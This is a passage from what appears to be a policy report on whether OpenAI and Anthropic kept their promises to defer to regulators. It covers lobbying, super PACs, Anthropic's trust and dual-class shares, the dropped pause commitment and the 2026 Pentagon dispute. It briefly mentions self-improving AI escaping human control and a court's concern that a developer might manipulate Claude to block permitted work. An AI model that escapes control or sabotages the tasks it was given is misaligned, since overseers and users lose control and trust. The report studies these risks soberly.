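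OpenAI did not endorse SB 53, but neither did it fight the bill as it had fought SB 1047. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat a company as compliant with California's rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This would reasonably spare companies duplicate reporting, but signing the EU's code was voluntary, as were the federal agreements, which each company would negotiate for itself. When the bill became law, OpenAI welcomed the room it left for a federal standard. Anthropic had endorsed the bill before it passed, which suggests that its requirements were acceptable to at least one frontier developer.

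In 2026 OpenAI supported a state bill on catastrophic risk, SB 3444 in Illinois. The bill would protect the developer of a frontier model from liability if the model contributed to a disaster, such as the death of 100 people or $1 billion in property damage. The protection would apply only if the developer had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly.

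There is some case for a liability shield of this kind, because developers can't foresee everything a customer will do and the shield would give them a reason to publish safety reports. But a company that had been careless but not reckless would keep its protection, and victims would have to prove recklessness against a firm that holds most of the evidence. This is hard to reconcile with the "clear responsibility" Altman had wanted companies to have.

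In 2024, OpenAI's main argument against SB 1047 was that the federal government should handle such matters. Supporting SB 3444 also weakens that argument, because both are state bills about the same extreme harms from the same kind of model. OpenAI could reply that Congress had still not acted and that states might as well adopt compatible rules in the meantime, but Wiener had said much the same about SB 1047.

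### Leading the Future

OpenAI's critics often cite Leading the Future, a super PAC that launched in August 2025. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that it launched with more than $100 million from donors including OpenAI president Greg Brockman, investor Ron Conway and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has a stake in OpenAI. The group backs candidates who favour AI development and has supported preempting state AI laws without an equivalent federal standard. Hashim describes its aim as discouraging politicians from regulating AI at all.

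How much of this counts against OpenAI depends on how separate the company is from the group. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy*, published on 1 June 2026, OpenAI wrote that it had given nothing to any super PAC, candidate or campaign. It said that Brockman and his wife, Anna, had supported the group in a personal capacity, that OpenAI neither directed the group's activities nor had "visibility into their operations", and that no outside political group spoke for the company.

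No evidence has emerged that OpenAI's own money went to the group. The claim that the company is separate from the group is harder to accept in full, because Hashim and Irwin report that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, helped found it. He may have helped in his spare time, but he runs OpenAI's policy work and would have known what the company wanted from lawmakers.

Many OpenAI employees were unhappy about the donation. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that some criticised it as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. Brockman said in a May interview that he did not agree with all of the group's spending. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that Kwon showed staff the June statement before OpenAI published it.

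The Brockmans had given Leading the Future $25 million in 2025, and the group had expected another $25 million in early 2026. About ten days after the company's statement, Brockman told staff in a message that he had "no plans to donate more at this time" and felt terrible about how the group kept "reflecting on the company". The New York Times first reported this on 30 September. In July, a group of employees had said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance.

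Leading the Future has had little to show for its money. By mid-October it had spent $28.4 million, by Hashim and Irwin's count, and $8.2 million of that went on opposing Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored his state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Bores lost his primary, but the winner, Micah Lasher, has since called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Much of the group's latest spending went to races that were not close. It even put $200,000 behind a congressman who co-sponsored a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act. It reported no new donations in the third quarter, and a spokesman for Conway said that Conway regretted giving. (Hashim is openly critical of the group, though the spending figures come from its official filings.)

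The super PAC is weaker evidence about OpenAI than Kwon's letter or the 2025 submission, which the company wrote itself. But a $25 million gift from OpenAI's president can still influence a legislator considering an AI bill, whether or not the company approved the gift. In June, OpenAI asked people to judge it by what it says and does publicly. That standard is reasonable, and the company's own lobbying record is enough to assess OpenAI's promise without the super PAC.

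### An international body

Altman has been more consistent about international rules. In the Financial Times in 2026, he proposed a US-led forum, modelled on the IAEA, that would certify countries, companies and safety standards. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* explains that countries and companies would have to comply to get access to frontier models and markets. He made a similar proposal to the Senate in 2023, suggesting that the United States could use its power over the supply of AI chips to bring other countries in.

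If the forum could refuse to certify a company, it would have much the same power as the licensing agency Altman proposed in 2023. So he seems to have returned to supporting outside approval about a year after he called it disastrous. His essay with Brockman that November also called for limits on the most advanced systems.

An international forum would probably take years to set up, because governments would have to agree on its powers and on who runs it. In the meantime, OpenAI can support the idea without changing anything it does. A national agency, such as the one Dario Amodei has proposed, would be quicker to create. If the forum rewards compliance with access to frontier models, OpenAI also has a commercial interest in how the forum uses that reward, because it sells those models.

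### Which reading fits

OpenAI's record can be read generously as consistent support for federal or international rules on the most powerful AI systems, without heavy regulation of others. A more critical reading is that the company supports regulation in general but withdraws its support whenever a binding rule becomes likely.

| OpenAI's choice | Generous reading | Critical reading |
|---|---|---|
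| EU white paper, 2022 | Fits. GPT-3 was not a frontier danger | Fits in part. OpenAI sought to weaken a draft law but did not oppose it |
| Opposition to SB 1047, 2024 | Fits. It was a state bill | Fits. It matched Altman's request and was close to passing |
| Submission on preemption, 2025 | Poor fit. It offered no binding federal rule | Fits |
| Altman's testimony, 2025 | Poor fit. He rejected prior approval at the federal level | Fits |
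| Response to SB 53, 2025 | Fits. OpenAI wanted one standard | Fits in part. OpenAI did not try to stop it |
| Support for SB 3444, 2026 | Poor fit. It was a state bill | Fits. The bill would reduce OpenAI's liability |
| Proposal for an international forum, 2026 | Fits | Fits only because the forum is far off |

Until the end of 2024, OpenAI's actions were at least as consistent with sincere support for regulation as with insincere support. Altman told senators in May 2023 that licensing should come later and cover only a few systems. That November, about three months before Wiener introduced SB 1047, he again said that heavy regulation could wait. Someone who sincerely supported federal licensing could therefore have opposed the bill.

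In 2025, the federal government had no binding rules for frontier models, and OpenAI had the attention of the White House and the Senate. It asked the White House for protection from state regulation and warned the Senate against the kind of approval requirement it had once requested. The generous reading, that OpenAI wanted federal rules, cannot explain these choices, because a company that wanted such rules would have asked for them.

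Some evidence also counts against the critical reading. OpenAI did not campaign against SB 53, which passed, and Altman's 2026 proposal would restrict his own company if governments adopted it. Altman may also have changed his mind twice for good reasons, first because of Chinese competition and then because models became more dangerous. If so, he was sincere, but his 2023 promise was no more reliable.

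OpenAI dropped its promise to let a government agency decide whether its most powerful models were safe enough to release. It opposed the bill that came closest to the regulation it had described, and Altman then argued against the idea of prior approval. The best argument for rating the promise "untested" is that Congress never passed a licensing law, so OpenAI never had to obey or defy one. This report doesn't use that rating because its test also covers whether a company backed a suitable binding rule while one was under consideration. Altman's proposal for an international forum is a new promise and remains untested.

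## Anthropic's case for outside limits and its own commitments

Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with six colleagues, has been more direct than Altman about who gave AI executives their power. In November 2025, the CBS programme *60 Minutes* asked him who had elected him and Altman. He replied, "No one," and said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making decisions about AI. Two months later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he counted AI companies among the groups that might use powerful AI to take control. In September 2026, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "society must have a say in how this technology is used."

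These remarks are too vague to grade because they don't specify a decision or a body that would make it. Anthropic's actions are more specific. It gave an outside trust the power to choose most of its board, let members of the public write principles for an experimental model, and asked lawmakers for binding rules. It also promised to stop training under certain conditions but later withdrew that promise.

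### A trust that chooses most of the board

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors pursue a public mission as well as profit but does little to make them do so. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a second safeguard the company added, a trust that holds a class of stock called Class T. The stock pays the trustees nothing, but it lets them elect and remove directors. They could elect more directors as Anthropic got older and raised more money, and eventually a majority of the board.

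According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the five trustees have no financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The trust differs from Google's 2019 council, whose members Google picked, and from Meta's Oversight Board, which has no say over who runs Meta.

One of the Trust's five seats is empty. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank. None of the four built a career in AI safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

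Almost all of the trustees' power comes from choosing directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the Trust as opaque but able to stop company decisions. If the Trust can stop decisions, its main way of doing so is to appoint directors who will vote against management.

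In early October 2026 the Trust could not have been sure of winning such a vote. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists seven board seats, four of them for the Trust to fill. One of those four was vacant, so the board had three directors chosen by the Trust (Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan) and three chosen by shareholders, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. As chief executive, Amodei breaks ties, so his side would have won an evenly split vote for as long as the seat stayed empty. The trustees could have ended this by filling the seat, so it was not a trick by the company.

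Stockholders can also change the Trust without its consent. Anthropic called this a failsafe for an experimental arrangement and said in 2023 that the required majority would rise as the Trust's power grew, but it did not publish the figure. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that outsiders could not judge how independent the trustees were without knowing how easily investors could overrule them. The charter contains no such override, loops found, so it is presumably in the trust agreement, which is not public.

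### What the founders gained from the listing

Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, confirmed that the Trust would continue to elect a majority of the board and disclosed a new kind of share for the founders.

| Share class | Who holds it | What it controls |
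|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of most directors |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few specified matters |
| A | The public, founders and other investors | The remaining 49.9% |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | No vote, except where the law requires one |

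In *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) quotes the filing's warning that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". The founders each own about 240 million ordinary shares, and Lichtenberg's figures imply that together they own about a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. If they all do, they will control just over half of the general vote with about 2% of the stock.

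If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow those of the public. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days. The Trust's share has no expiry date, so the trustees may well become more important as the founders leave.

The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the founders' share was meant to insulate them from pressure by outside shareholders. That is a respectable purpose, because a company that might delay a product for safety reasons needs some protection from investors who would oppose the delay. Amodei also has less formal power than Zuckerberg, who controls Meta's votes alone and does not answer to a trust.

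But Anthropic's leaders had never held extra votes before, and they acquired them about a year after Amodei said he was uncomfortable with so few people deciding. By Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the founders and employees can overrule the Trust, whose directors could dismiss Amodei, if both groups agree. Many employees joined because of the company's stated mission, so requiring their agreement is a better check than a founders' veto would be, though it is still a check from inside the company.

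Anthropic has given the Trust the board seats it promised. The company's willingness to accept an unwelcome decision from the trustees is untested, because they have had no public dispute with management.

### Principles from about 1,000 Americans

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a "constitution", a document that sets out how the model should behave. In the original method, a model criticised and revised its own answers using a list of principles, most of which Anthropic's staff wrote or chose. In 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried letting the public write such a list.

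They recruited 1,094 Americans, roughly representative of the country by age, sex, income and region, who also had to show some familiarity with AI. The experiment then went like this:

1. Participants used Polis, an online tool on which people vote on each other's statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.
2. The researchers removed statements that were duplicates, hateful or off the subject.
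3. Polis sorted the voters into two groups by their pattern of answers. The researchers kept statements that had support in both groups.
4. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions that a model could apply in training.
5. They trained one small model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, then compared the two.

About half of the ideas in the public's version overlapped with Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people. Models trained on the two versions did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who talked to them found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a standard test covering nine social categories, such as age and disability.

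This was more direct than OpenAI's 2025 survey, in which staff decided what to take from the public's answers, because Anthropic trained a model on the public's principles. Its staff still made important choices when they cleaned up the statements and decided how much agreement was enough. Requiring support from both groups also left the most divisive questions unanswered. For instance, participants disagreed over whether a model should put the common good before individual liberty, so neither view was included.

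Anthropic never replaced Claude's constitution with the public's. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights. In January 2026, it published a very different constitution, a long essay that explains the company's reasoning to the model. Anthropic's staff wrote it, with comments from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude. The announcement did not describe a public process like the one in 2023.

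An essay on a model's character is harder for 1,000 people to write than a list of rules, and a document assembled by vote might contradict itself. Neither problem explains why Anthropic could not put a few narrow questions to a panel and adopt the answers. The constitution does include one unusual restraint on the company, which is that Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. But Anthropic can rewrite that instruction whenever it likes, and it also trains the model that is supposed to follow it.

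Anthropic called the 2023 project an experiment and did not promise to follow the results, so there is no pledge here to grade.

### Which laws it supported

In July 2023, two months after Altman's first testimony, Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that powerful new models should have to pass a range of safety tests, including some by third parties and government experts, before release. He compared the models to cars and aeroplanes.

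California's SB 1047 would have required safety tests and, in its early form, let the state act against a developer before any disaster had occurred. In a July 2024 letter, Anthropic offered to support the bill if the legislature removed most of the state's power to enforce the law before harm occurred and dropped a planned state agency. It wanted the bill to rely instead on holding companies liable for catastrophes, with courts considering the quality of their safety plans.

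The legislature made many of the changes. On 21 August, the day OpenAI sent its letter opposing the bill, Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that the benefits of the new version "likely outweigh its costs", but added that Anthropic was not certain of this. His letter was useful to the bill's supporters but was not an endorsement. Musk expressed firmer support in a post five days later.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei wrote that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks of AI would take or how best to test for them, so a law written then might have produced pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic had concluded that the right approach at the time was transparency, which meant requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures, tests and serious incidents, and using the evidence to write better laws later.

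This argument has considerable merit, because tests for dangerous capabilities were crude in 2024. But it fits poorly with Amodei's 2023 testimony, in which he asked for mandatory tests before release without suggesting that it was too early for them. SB 1047 came closer to that request than any other proposal at the time, and Anthropic's main contribution was to make the bill milder.

Anthropic supported the transparency laws that followed without such reservations. It endorsed California's SB 53 in September 2025, before the outcome was known, and Amodei says it helped to pass New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. These laws are binding and fit the company's description, so Anthropic passes the test used for the other firms. They also added little burden, because Anthropic was already publishing a safety framework.

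Anthropic's position on preemption hurt it more, at least in Washington. In June 2025 Amodei wrote in The New York Times against a proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, when OpenAI was asking the Trump administration for relief from state laws. That October David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. Amodei has kept to the position since. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as saying that a federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling".

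### Money for candidates

Anthropic spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, compared with Meta's $26 million. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards and opposes preempting state laws unless a federal standard replaces them. The group is in effect a rival to Leading the Future, the super PAC that OpenAI's president helped fund.

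Anthropic itself made the gift, so it can't call the gift an executive's private business. The money also supported rules that would bind Anthropic, which is much easier to reconcile with a promise to defer to lawmakers than Meta's spending is. The objection to Meta's spending still partly applies, because Anthropic has an interest in which rules it gets.

### An agency that could block a release

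By June 2026 Amodei thought that transparency was no longer enough. He pointed to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose skill at finding security flaws had alarmed governments and banks, and proposed regulating frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to undergo tests by a qualified third party in four areas:

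- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of human control over the AI
- automated research that could speed up the other three

The government could then block a model that presented unacceptable risks, or reverse its release. Officials, or private organisations licensed and inspected by the government, could do the testing. Amodei would limit the power to the four risks and add protections against political favouritism, a practical concern for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon that year.

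This is a full deference pledge, because a government agency would make a binding decision about whether a model is safe enough to release. The agency would closely resemble the licensing agency that Altman requested in 2023 and argued against two years later. It would also be stricter than Hassabis's standards body, which would begin with voluntary reviews.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which set out five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, a speed limit on models that improve their successors, and a general power to pace the most advanced work. The last would let the government stop a company from training a model, not only from releasing it, if safety had fallen behind.

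He also opposed any weakening of liability. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability". SB 3444, the Illinois bill that OpenAI supported, would have given companies almost exactly that protection.

Anthropic has partly kept its promise to accept regulation. It backed three binding laws and opposed preemption when that was unpopular with the government, but it weakened the bill that would have constrained it most. Its pledge to accept a federal agency's veto is untested. A bill that included the veto but left out something else Anthropic wanted, such as the limit to four risks, would test it.

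### The promise to pause

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorted models into levels by how dangerous their tested capabilities were, and required stronger security and safeguards at each level. If a model reached a level before the matching safeguards were ready, the company would pause training or delay release until they were. The policy allowed an exception for extreme emergencies, which did not include a competitor's progress.

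This was an ordinary safety promise, because Anthropic itself ran the tests and judged the results. But it had a clear trigger and did not depend on what anyone else did. It also led Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 under the next level of safeguards in May 2025, because the company could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon.

In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. It explained that its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had done much less than it had hoped in 2023, when it expected frameworks like its own to become law. It also said that one company might not be able to provide the security needed at the highest levels without government help. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that Anthropic would not help anyone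 by stopping training while competitors were "blazing ahead".

In its new policy, Anthropic replaced the commitment with promises to report publicly on risk at regular intervals, publish a plan for safety work, and match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts. Its leaders would consider a delay if they thought both that Anthropic was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

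The point about competitors, which Altman also makes, is a serious one. But Anthropic knew this in 2023. Its rivals were then, if anything, further ahead, and it made the promise anyway. A commitment to pause only matters at the moment when pausing is expensive, and the company withdrew it as that moment approached. Microsoft also waited for a law that never came, and its ban on facial recognition for police stayed in place. (The comparison flatters Microsoft, which was giving up one minor product.)

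The old policy required Anthropic to consult the Trust before the board changed the policy. The change was a very direct test of the Trust's purpose, and no trustee is known to have objected to it.

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. It did so openly, with a published explanation, and some of the explanation was good.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, an attack on the company signed by many prominent people. The statement says Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control "yet races to build it first", and accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors, staff and the public. It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, counted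 about 430 signatures by the following evening.

The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the economist Oliver Hart. They share a distrust of Anthropic's power but agree on little else. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, notes that they ranged from AI safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. Nate Soares, whose institute thinks the race to superintelligence should stop, can't mean the same thing by "safe" as Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement.

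One of the organisers' three charges was that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to the public as a danger and to investors as an advantage. The filing supports this. Mowshowitz reads it as making self-improvement the core of the business plan, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. In September Amodei had written that self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all".

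They also pointed out, accurately, that Anthropic had weakened its safety framework. The statement's word "quietly" is unfair, though, because the company announced the change and gave an interview about it. The last charge, that Anthropic lobbied to weaken safety bills, fits its letter on SB 1047 but not its later record.

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei defends the strategy under attack by arguing that a leading company can pull the whole industry towards better practices, because rivals copy whatever attracts staff and customers. He denies that this means racing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, and says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He also concedes the critics' central point, that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He and his critics disagree about which effect is larger, and nobody has a good way to measure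 either.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

The same essay announced several new restraints. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, gives the details:

- Anthropic put off the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by then.
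- It is moving more than 100 technical staff from work on capabilities to safety and security, after dozens who moved earlier.
- It had held back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and limited the use of one model inside the company.
- It will wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable.

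Amodei wrote that no incident prompted the six-week training delay. This makes the delay better evidence than OpenAI's September pause, which followed a breach. In ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he calls six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The real loss is probably smaller, since Anthropic did not pause its smaller experiments and expects them to make up some of the time. Investors did not seem worried, as the shares rose 15.9% that day.

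The delay also went further than Anthropic had led people to expect. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that the company would admit outside evaluators on its own but wait for the whole industry to join before carrying out the rest of its pacing plan. A month later, Anthropic slowed down alone, nine months after dropping its promise to do so.

The 14-day wait is a weaker measure. It is meant to give people time to find a serious fault in a new model before that model helps build the next one. Amodei wants the law to require more than 60 days. The difference may honestly reflect how much restraint a company thinks it can exercise while its competitors exercise none, which is his argument for a law. It also means Anthropic runs its own models on a schedule that its chief executive thinks is too fast.

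In September Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators permanent access of the kind an employee has (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). The evaluators check whether the company follows its own safety practices and report incidents. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed internal data and interviewed staff. It reported in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, a finding that might have been unwelcome to a company trying to look cautious before a stock market listing.

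The evaluators can criticise but can't stop anything. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The 2023 policy tied a pause to a published standard, but a pause now depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe. In January, they will decide whether six weeks was enough.

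## How AI companies responded when the US government intervened in 2026

AI executives have mostly promised to defer to laws and regulators that don't exist yet, but in 2026 they had to respond to the current government. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow every lawful military use of their models. In the summer, officials restricted or delayed access to several new models. Later in the year, the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the government, reportedly asked two companies to pause their research on cryptography. These actions all came from the executive branch rather than Congress.

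### The Pentagon's demand

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the history of the first dispute. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms let the military use it for offensive cyber operations and to analyse foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and couldn't see how the military used Claude.

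In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two.

On 26 February, Amodei (2026) explained the two refusals in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. His main objection to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved, was that current models were too unreliable to power them. He thought such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, and had offered to help the Pentagon improve them. His objection to mass domestic surveillance was about values. He accepted that some of it might be legal, but only because the law had not caught up with AI, which can combine purchased records of people's movements and web browsing into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

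Two days earlier, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had given Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He called its concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon's other suppliers had never raised them. If Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger and the second as essential.

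At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. He wrote that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Amodei had made a similar point about himself three months earlier, telling *60 Minutes* that no one had elected him.

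The formal letter that Anthropic received on 4 March was narrower than Hegseth's post. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter covered only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts. He said Anthropic would sue, and would supply its models at nominal cost until the military had replaced them. That same morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the case against Anthropic, emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and told him "we are very close here".

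### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. The dates below come from Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* and the California court's orders, including the one posted online as *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, California | Granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction |
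| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington | Refused to suspend the label while the case continued |
| 27 August | District court, California | Ruled that the label and the wider bans were illegal |
| 25 September | Appeals court, Washington | Upheld the label under the second law, by two votes to one |

In August the California judge, Rita Lin, found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon had argued that Anthropic might have a back door into Claude, but largely abandoned this claim in court. Nobody disputed that Anthropic cannot change or shut down a model once the military has it. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to buy its AI from someone else.

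The Washington court was readier to trust the Pentagon's judgment on national security. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing permitted work. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority held that a supplier's motive doesn't matter under this law. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, because she thought Congress had written it to stop "nefarious actors" who use deception. (CCIA is a technology trade group that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did some employees of OpenAI and Google.)

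Both cases may continue. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal the August ruling. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the other case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) argues that the court will probably grant the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems.

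Amodei wrote in his February statement that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". Anthropic partly kept this pledge to defer. It gave up most of its restrictions, and after one of its executives had asked about Claude's role in a military operation, Amodei confirmed that the company had no objection. But whether to use autonomous weapons is surely a military decision, and Anthropic would not leave that decision to the Pentagon when it involved Anthropic's own product. The pledge could also be counted as kept, because Amodei stated both exceptions alongside it and they had been in the company's military terms from the start.

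### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon on the day of Anthropic's deadline. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) quotes the contract, which allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". Anthropic had rejected nearly the same words. OpenAI nevertheless said it had the same two red lines as Anthropic, and a third against high-stakes automated decisions, such as social credit scores.

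The contract is weaker than that list suggests. OpenAI's models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", but the Pentagon writes its own policy. OpenAI says the Pentagon must follow the laws and policies in force when the contract was signed, even if they change later, but the published clauses do not state this outright.

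On 2 March, OpenAI and the Pentagon strengthened the surveillance terms of their agreement to bar deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon also confirmed that the NSA and its other intelligence agencies would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services. Buying such data is legal, so OpenAI appears to have won a limit that goes beyond existing law, although the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave the Pentagon some discretion. The Pentagon accepted this limit within days of punishing Anthropic for insisting on a similar one.

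OpenAI also kept more practical control than Anthropic had. It provides its models only through the cloud, has "full discretion" over its safety systems, and assigns security-cleared engineers to the work. If the Pentagon mainly feared that a supplier might interfere with a mission, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried it more than Anthropic's.

Altman has said that government should be more powerful than companies. The statement is too general to grade because he named no decision that OpenAI would give up. OpenAI's agreement with the government doesn't test it well, since OpenAI gained a customer by signing. To its credit, OpenAI told the government that Anthropic should not be labelled a supply chain risk, and asked it to offer every AI company the same terms.

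### Delays to new models

By mid-July, Washington had intervened twice in about five weeks to restrict or delay access to frontier models. Axios reported that the first intervention concerned Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and the second OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Officials feared cyberattacks. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* describes a joint warning by intelligence agencies that AI-assisted attacks may be months rather than years away. The agencies named no company, but industry discussion had centred on Anthropic's two models.

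The legal basis for these interventions is unclear. Axios called them "improvised regulation" and cited no law authorising them. It also didn't report whether officials gave orders or made requests, or what the companies had to do before going ahead. The administration was publicly opposing anything resembling an approval agency for AI.

There may have been more such cases. In December, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime" and could not fully explain why officials kept it secret.

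Both companies seem to have gone along with the delays. Neither Axios nor VandeHei mentions a refusal or a lawsuit, and Anthropic was willing to go to court, since it was already suing the government over the Pentagon's label. Anthropic had also cooperated closely with the government on Mythos. It briefed senior officials before giving anyone outside the company access to the model in April, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The court also cites news reports that the NSA began using Mythos that month, weeks after Trump told every agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

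The interventions resembled the federal veto that Amodei had proposed in June, but as far as the public knows they had none of the legal limits he wanted, so they don't test his pledge to accept the veto he proposed. A long and expensive delay would be good evidence that a company will defer to the government, but it's not known what these delays cost, or what officials would have done if either company had released its model anyway.

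### The request to pause cryptography research

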